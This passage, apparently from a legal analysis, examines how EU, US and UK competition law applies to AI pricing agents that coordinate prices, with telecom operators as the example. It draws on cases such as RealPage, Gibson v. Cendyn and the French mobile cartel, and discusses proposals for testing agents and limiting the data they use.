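Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. In *Autonomization and Antitrust*, Thomas describes a concerted practice as practical cooperation that firms knowingly substitute for the risks of competing. Observing a rival and reacting to it does not count. The UK's Competition Act 1998 has almost the same wording as Article 101.

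The EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that a single meeting between competitors can be enough for a concerted practice, and that the discussion need not concern the prices customers pay. The case involved five Dutch mobile operators that met once, in June 2001, and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers.

A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, requires an agreement, which can be unspoken. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide markets are automatically illegal, whatever their benefits. Courts weigh the harms and benefits of most other agreements. An individual convicted of price-fixing faces up to ten years in prison.

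### Why parallel conduct is usually lawful

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, the leading American case on parallel conduct, customers accused telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint in 2007 because each company might have decided independently to stay in its own territory.

In 2015, an appeals court ruled for four mobile carriers that had all raised the price of a text message. A T-Mobile executive had called the increases collusive in an email, but the court found too little evidence of an agreement, and tacit collusion alone does not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. By the same reasoning, an agent's note that its goal is to avoid a price war would not prove an agreement with its rival.

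American courts therefore look for "plus factors", meaning evidence beyond the parallel conduct. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), the Third Circuit lists three: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. Where a few firms dominate a market, the first two often prove little, because each firm can see that its rivals would respond to a price cut with their own.

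Conduct against a firm's own interest is even weaker evidence of conspiracy when an agent sets the price. Some of the language models and Q-learners in the pricing experiments passed up profitable price cuts by mistake, and a court might take such an error, caused by bad training, as a sign of conspiracy.

### Dominance held by several firms

Article 102 of the EU treaty bans the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold together without an agreement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted in September, set out four factors for establishing collective dominance based on tacit coordination:

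| Factor | How the guidelines interpret it |
|---|---|
| The firms can reach a common understanding | Easier if they are similar and the market is stable, but algorithms from third parties may help unequal firms too |
| Each can tell whether the others keep to it | AI may make an opaque market easier to observe |
| Something credible deters deviation | Nobody has to prove a threat or actual retaliation, and the prospect of normal competition may be enough |
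| Outsiders cannot undo it | Neither other competitors nor customers are strong enough to break the coordination |

The Commission acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 in this way, but expects that algorithms may lead to more such findings.

Holding a dominant position is lawful, so an authority must also prove an abuse. The guidelines deal with conduct that excludes rivals, although their account of dominance also applies to excessive prices. They would therefore apply more directly to two incumbents that jointly keep a newcomer off a shared band than to two that only charge too much.

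Collective dominance can also rest on joint ventures or cooperation agreements, if these lead firms to act as one in the market. Operators that share a network already have such links, but an authority would still have to show that the links affect how the operators compete.

Telecoms regulators in the EU can also intervene without proving an abuse. If they find that several operators jointly hold significant market power, which is equivalent to collective dominance, they can order them to give others access or limit wholesale prices. In 2006, Spain's regulator used this power to make the country's three mobile networks open up to virtual operators, which sell service over someone else's network. But such findings are hard to defend, and a Dutch court annulled one against KPN and VodafoneZiggo in 2020. American law has no close equivalent to this power.

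### Shared pricing software in court

In the *Eturas* case, a Lithuanian booking platform sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts, then applied the cap through its software. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. However, evidence that the platform had sent the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

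American courts have dealt with software that recommends prices. RealPage sells such software to landlords, and the Justice Department sued it in 2024 over its use of their confidential data. The company settled in November 2025. It accepted a monitor for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025), but paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reports. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the main terms:

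- The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent.
- Confidential data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

A judge has since approved the settlement, according to WSOC-TV. The settlement did not resolve whether the software had broken the law. Other claims continue, and a federal court has let a group of states proceed against RealPage and three landlords, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

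Two appeals courts have ruled in cases about hotels that used pricing software from the same supplier, Cendyn. According to the plaintiffs in both cases, Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations.

| | Las Vegas hotels (*Gibson v. Cendyn*) | Atlantic City hotels (*Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*) |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Ninth Circuit, August 2025 | Third Circuit, July 2026 |
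| When the hotels adopted the software | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Did the guests allege that it pooled confidential data? | No | Yes |
| Did they pursue a claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves? | Dropped on appeal | Yes |
| Result | Case dismissed | Case may proceed |

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, the Ninth Circuit compared hotel pricing software to a market research firm that several hotels hire independently. Each hotel learns what customers want but still has a reason to undercut the others. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

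In Atlantic City, guests alleged that each hotel supplied its current prices and occupancy, knew that its rivals did the same, and followed the recommendations it received. According to the complaint, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more. American consumer prices rose by about 14% over those years, so inflation may account for much of the increase. The Third Circuit thought that a hotel losing guests should have cut its prices to fill its casino, and could think of no reason except collusion why it didn't. Badly trained agents could also explain this. The guests now have to prove their allegations.

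A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* describes the two rulings as a split between the courts. They seem largely compatible, since the Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information. The Ninth Circuit also left open whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to a third party. Rival operators that let one supplier run their pricing agents would raise this question.

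The American Antitrust Institute argues in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the ruling exempts rivals' use of the same pricing software from scrutiny, even though experts agree that the practice can raise prices.

### State laws on pricing algorithms

California amended its competition law with AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026. *Business and Professions Code § 16729* bans the use or distribution of a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing another person to adopt the price or commercial term it recommends. A large operator that forced a smaller one to accept a roaming rate recommended by shared software could break this rule.

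The law targets algorithms shared by separate firms. It does not affect firms that use their own pricing tools, according to a statement quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. The new bans would therefore probably not cover two operators whose separately built agents learned to keep prices high.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under California's competition law, whether or not the case involves an algorithm. The California Legislature's *AB 325* analysis explains that a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible, but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could help customers who have seen operators' prices rise together but have no access to the operators' software.

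New York's law, which covers only residential rents, treats a landlord's use of certain rent-setting algorithms as an unlawful agreement if the landlord acts knowingly or with reckless disregard. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) calls it the first state ban on setting rents by algorithm and reports several lawsuits against New York's new pricing laws. Under a similar law for telecoms, an authority would not have to prove that operators had agreed on anything.

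A second New York law requires firms to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A federal judge dismissed a constitutional challenge to the law in October 2025, according to JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* (2025). The law could apply to an operator that personalises its tariffs, but it does not address coordination between rivals.

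### When operators may cooperate

Competition authorities expect mobile operators to cooperate more than most rivals do. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission recognises that sharing mobile infrastructure can cut costs and improve coverage. It generally judges such deals by their effects, unless they are a cover for a cartel. Sharing masts raises the fewest concerns, sharing active radio equipment raises more, and pooling spectrum raises the most, because it leaves operators less room to offer different services.

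At a minimum, each operator should keep control of its core network, remain free to invest on its own, and make its own retail, wholesale and spectrum decisions. The partners may exchange sensitive information only where the sharing arrangement strictly requires it.

The Commission applied similar principles in the Czech Republic, where the two largest operators, T-Mobile and O2, had divided the work of running a shared network. T-Mobile handled the west of the country and O2's side handled the east. The arrangement excluded Prague and Brno. The Commission feared that the terms of the deal would discourage each operator from upgrading its network alone. In 2022 it accepted binding commitments instead of ruling that the deal was illegal. The operators had to modernise equipment, improve the financial terms for an operator that wanted to invest alone, and limit the information they exchanged.

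If agents managed such a network, they could recreate the problem without any change to the contract. An agent might stop proposing upgrades in its half of the country if it learns that each one prompts the partner's agent to charge more for access in the other half. An authority that read only the contract would miss this.

Every month from 1997 to 2003, the French operators Orange, SFR and Bouygues told one another how many customers they had gained and lost, information they did not need for any shared network. *Anticompetitive agreements in the mobile telephony market* (2005), by the Conseil de la concurrence, then the French competition authority, notes that the figures had no bearing on future prices. The Conseil condemned the exchange anyway because there were only three operators, entry was difficult, and the secret figures influenced the operators' commercial decisions.

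From 2000 to 2002, the three also had an agreement to stabilise their market shares. Handwritten notes referred to the "pacification of the market". The monthly figures let each operator check that the others were complying. The authority fined the three a total of €534 million for both practices. The case matters to engineers because information that contains no prices can still help operators monitor a cartel.

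### Agents that report which channels they use

EU and American law can both allow two operators' agents to tell each other every few seconds which channels they are using, so that each can avoid the other's. The EU's 2023 guidelines allow competitors to exchange the information that sharing requires, and American courts do not treat such exchanges as automatically illegal. In the CBRS band, regulators designed the system so that rival databases exchange data.

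The law is less clear on how much the agents may report. A channel number and a power level are enough to avoid interference, but an agent might also report how busy each mast is. If operator A launches a cheap tariff and traffic on B's masts drops the next evening, A learns that it has won customers from B. If B then cuts its price, A can watch the traffic return. Such reports are far more detailed than the monthly national totals in the French case and could support the same kind of monitoring.

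Agents need current channel lists to avoid interference, so sharing only old data would not solve this problem. Operators could instead keep the reports away from their pricing staff and pricing agents, and delete them after use. It is uncertain whether an authority would accept a separation between two agents inside one firm, particularly if both feed the same language model.

If an agreement to use separate channels became an agreement to serve separate towns, it would be automatically illegal in the United States, even if it reduced interference.

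In the EU, a restrictive agreement can be exempt if it brings benefits and customers get a fair share of them. According to Thomas, Luxembourg's competition authority exempted a taxi app in 2018 that set one price for competing drivers, because customers benefited from the greater efficiency. Operators could make a similar argument for coordination that improves reception. They would struggle to make it for coordination that raises prices to relieve congestion, because in Zai and Berry's model the operators keep the gain and customers are worse off.

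### Agents that learn high roaming rates

Suppose two German hosts that have no contact with each other use separate agents to quote roaming rates to a Spanish operator, and both agents learn to quote just below the EU's cap. Under current US law, these parallel rates are not an agreement, and current EU law permits each host to adapt to what it observes.

Scholars disagree about how competition law applies when agents coordinate without anyone intending it. Thomas explains that a concerted practice requires firms to cooperate knowingly, while a learning agent's owner may not know that it has started to coordinate. The case is harder if the owner later notices that the agents never undercut each other and leaves them running, because the owner then knows about the high prices but still hasn't contacted the rival.

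The buyer's agent could link the two hosts by telling host B what host A has offered. If the aim is only to get a better price, this is ordinary bargaining. But if A used the buyer's agent to pass its pricing plans to B, the arrangement would resemble a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which rivals agree through a common partner. An investigator would need the messages to determine which had happened.

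An authority could also try to show collective dominance, but this would be difficult. If the hosts' rates are confidential, the authority would have to explain how each agent could tell whether its rival was still keeping its rates high. Q-learners kept prices high even when they couldn't see their rival's, so the rates might be high even if the agents can't tell. The authority would also have to prove that the rates were an abuse. A price cap is simpler because a regulator can enforce it without asking why the rates are high.

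### Agents that exchange offers and threats

Operators may buy roaming or transit from each other, so a wholesale offer sent through a common protocol such as A2A is normally lawful. But if one agent proposes a retail price of €20 and the rival's agent accepts, the firms have very likely made an illegal agreement. It doesn't matter that software sent the messages, or if one side later charges €19. American courts have long held that firms fix a price when they agree on it, even if they don't always stick to it.

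Using the same protocol proves much less. In *Gibson*, the hotels' independent purchases of the same product were not enough for a claim. A protocol that carries messages without recommending prices has even less influence on prices than that product.

An unanswered message is a harder case. Suppose A's agent writes that it will stop expanding a link if B cuts its retail tariff below €20. B's agent does not reply, and B's tariff stays at €20. Under *Eturas*, an authority could presume that B took part if B knew of the message and did not distance itself. If nobody at B read the message, a court would have to decide whether its receipt by the agent meant that B knew of it. In the United States, the threat could serve as a plus factor, but customers would still have to show that B had agreed. The bidders who sent coded threats in the 1996 spectrum auction settled without a finding of guilt,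 so their case did not resolve the question.

A criminal case would be even harder because prosecutors must prove an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, made this point about pricing software in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. He advised companies to know what data enter their pricing tools and where the results go.

Operators can protect themselves fairly easily by programming an agent to reject any message about retail prices, tell the sender it has done so, and alert a person. This would give an operator evidence that it had distanced itself from the message, and its staff would learn about the message in time to report it.

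### A wider definition of agreement

The American law professor Louis Kaplow has argued that the law should target coordinated high prices however firms achieve them, which would cover agents that collude without contact. Donald Turner, another American scholar, raised the main objection in 1962, that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore its rivals when it sets a price.

The objection is weaker for software. A court cannot remove a manager's knowledge of a rival's prices, but it could order an operator to retrain its pricing agent with a penalty for retaliation, as the CURB method does. A wider definition would also create uncertainty for honest firms, because an operator that trained its agent alone might be unable to predict that the agent would later coordinate with a rival's.

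American regulators have already tried to prohibit conduct that involved no agreement between competitors. The Federal Trade Commission ordered four makers of petrol additives to stop practices that made it easier for them to match prices, such as announcing price increases early. An appeals court overturned the order in 1984 because the agency had not shown that the practices were collusive or otherwise improper.

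### Testing agents for threats

In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for cutting prices. Authorities would test the software for this behaviour instead of looking for an agreement.

However, the result depends heavily on the test. In the audit of Q-learners, a single price cut usually lost money, but the best longer plan was profitable. A prosecutor could cite the first result as evidence of a threat, and the operator's lawyers could cite the second as evidence that the threat did not work. The authority would also need the rival's agent, as well as a good estimate of costs and demand to tell punishment from ordinary competition. If either agent keeps learning, the result may soon be out of date.

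Even a perfect test for threats would miss some high prices. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. In one result by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, one seller learns from experience and the other ignores its rival's moves. Neither can threaten the other, yet prices end up high and neither seller gains by switching to a different algorithm.

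The European Commission partly avoids the problem because it does not require proof of a threat to find collective dominance. But an authority still has to show that something credible deters deviation, which it could not do if prices stayed high by mistake. Tests are probably most useful as a screen. An authority could use them to decide which agents to investigate, and an operator could run them before deploying an agent.

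### Limits on data

The RealPage settlement restricts what data the software may learn from. Compliance with this restriction is easier to check than why the software set a particular price, because an auditor can look for a competitor's confidential figures in an agent's inputs without understanding its strategy. Operators would lose little by keeping such figures out of their pricing agents.

Such limits may not lower prices much where tariffs are public, because the agents in most of the pricing experiments kept prices high without confidential data. A much broader ban on using public prices could hurt customers by making it harder for a firm to notice and match a cheaper offer.

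### Liability of the firm that deploys the agent

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, much like an employee. An operator therefore cannot escape a fine by blaming its software for an agreement. This does not settle whether coordination is illegal when the agents never communicated.

Some scholars would go further and hold firms responsible for collusion they could have foreseen. The EU Court of Justice provided a model in 2016, when it held in *VM Remonts* that a firm can be liable for an outside contractor's part in a concerted practice if the firm could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and was prepared to accept the risk. A similar rule for agents would give operators a reason to test their agents before use and keep the results.

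It is hard to decide what an operator should have foreseen. Published experiments make it hard to claim that nobody knew pricing agents could collude, but an operator cannot inspect its rival's agent, and its own supplier may change the model without warning. Operators might stop using agents that improve service if they were liable for every high price, but they would have little reason to question a profitable agent if only suppliers were liable.

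### Acting without proof of collusion

British authorities can investigate a whole market and order changes even if no firm has broken the law. In 2014, after a two-year inquiry, the Competition Commission concluded that cement makers were coordinating. It ordered one of them to sell a plant and restricted the data that the industry could publish. The European Commission proposed a similar power in 2020, as Thomas notes, but it did not become law in that form.

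Such powers suit cases involving agents because the authority does not have to prove what each firm knew. But firms may have to sell assets or change their systems even though they followed the rules. A two-year inquiry is also slow compared with software, since an agent that quotes a new roaming rate every minute would set about a million rates in that time.
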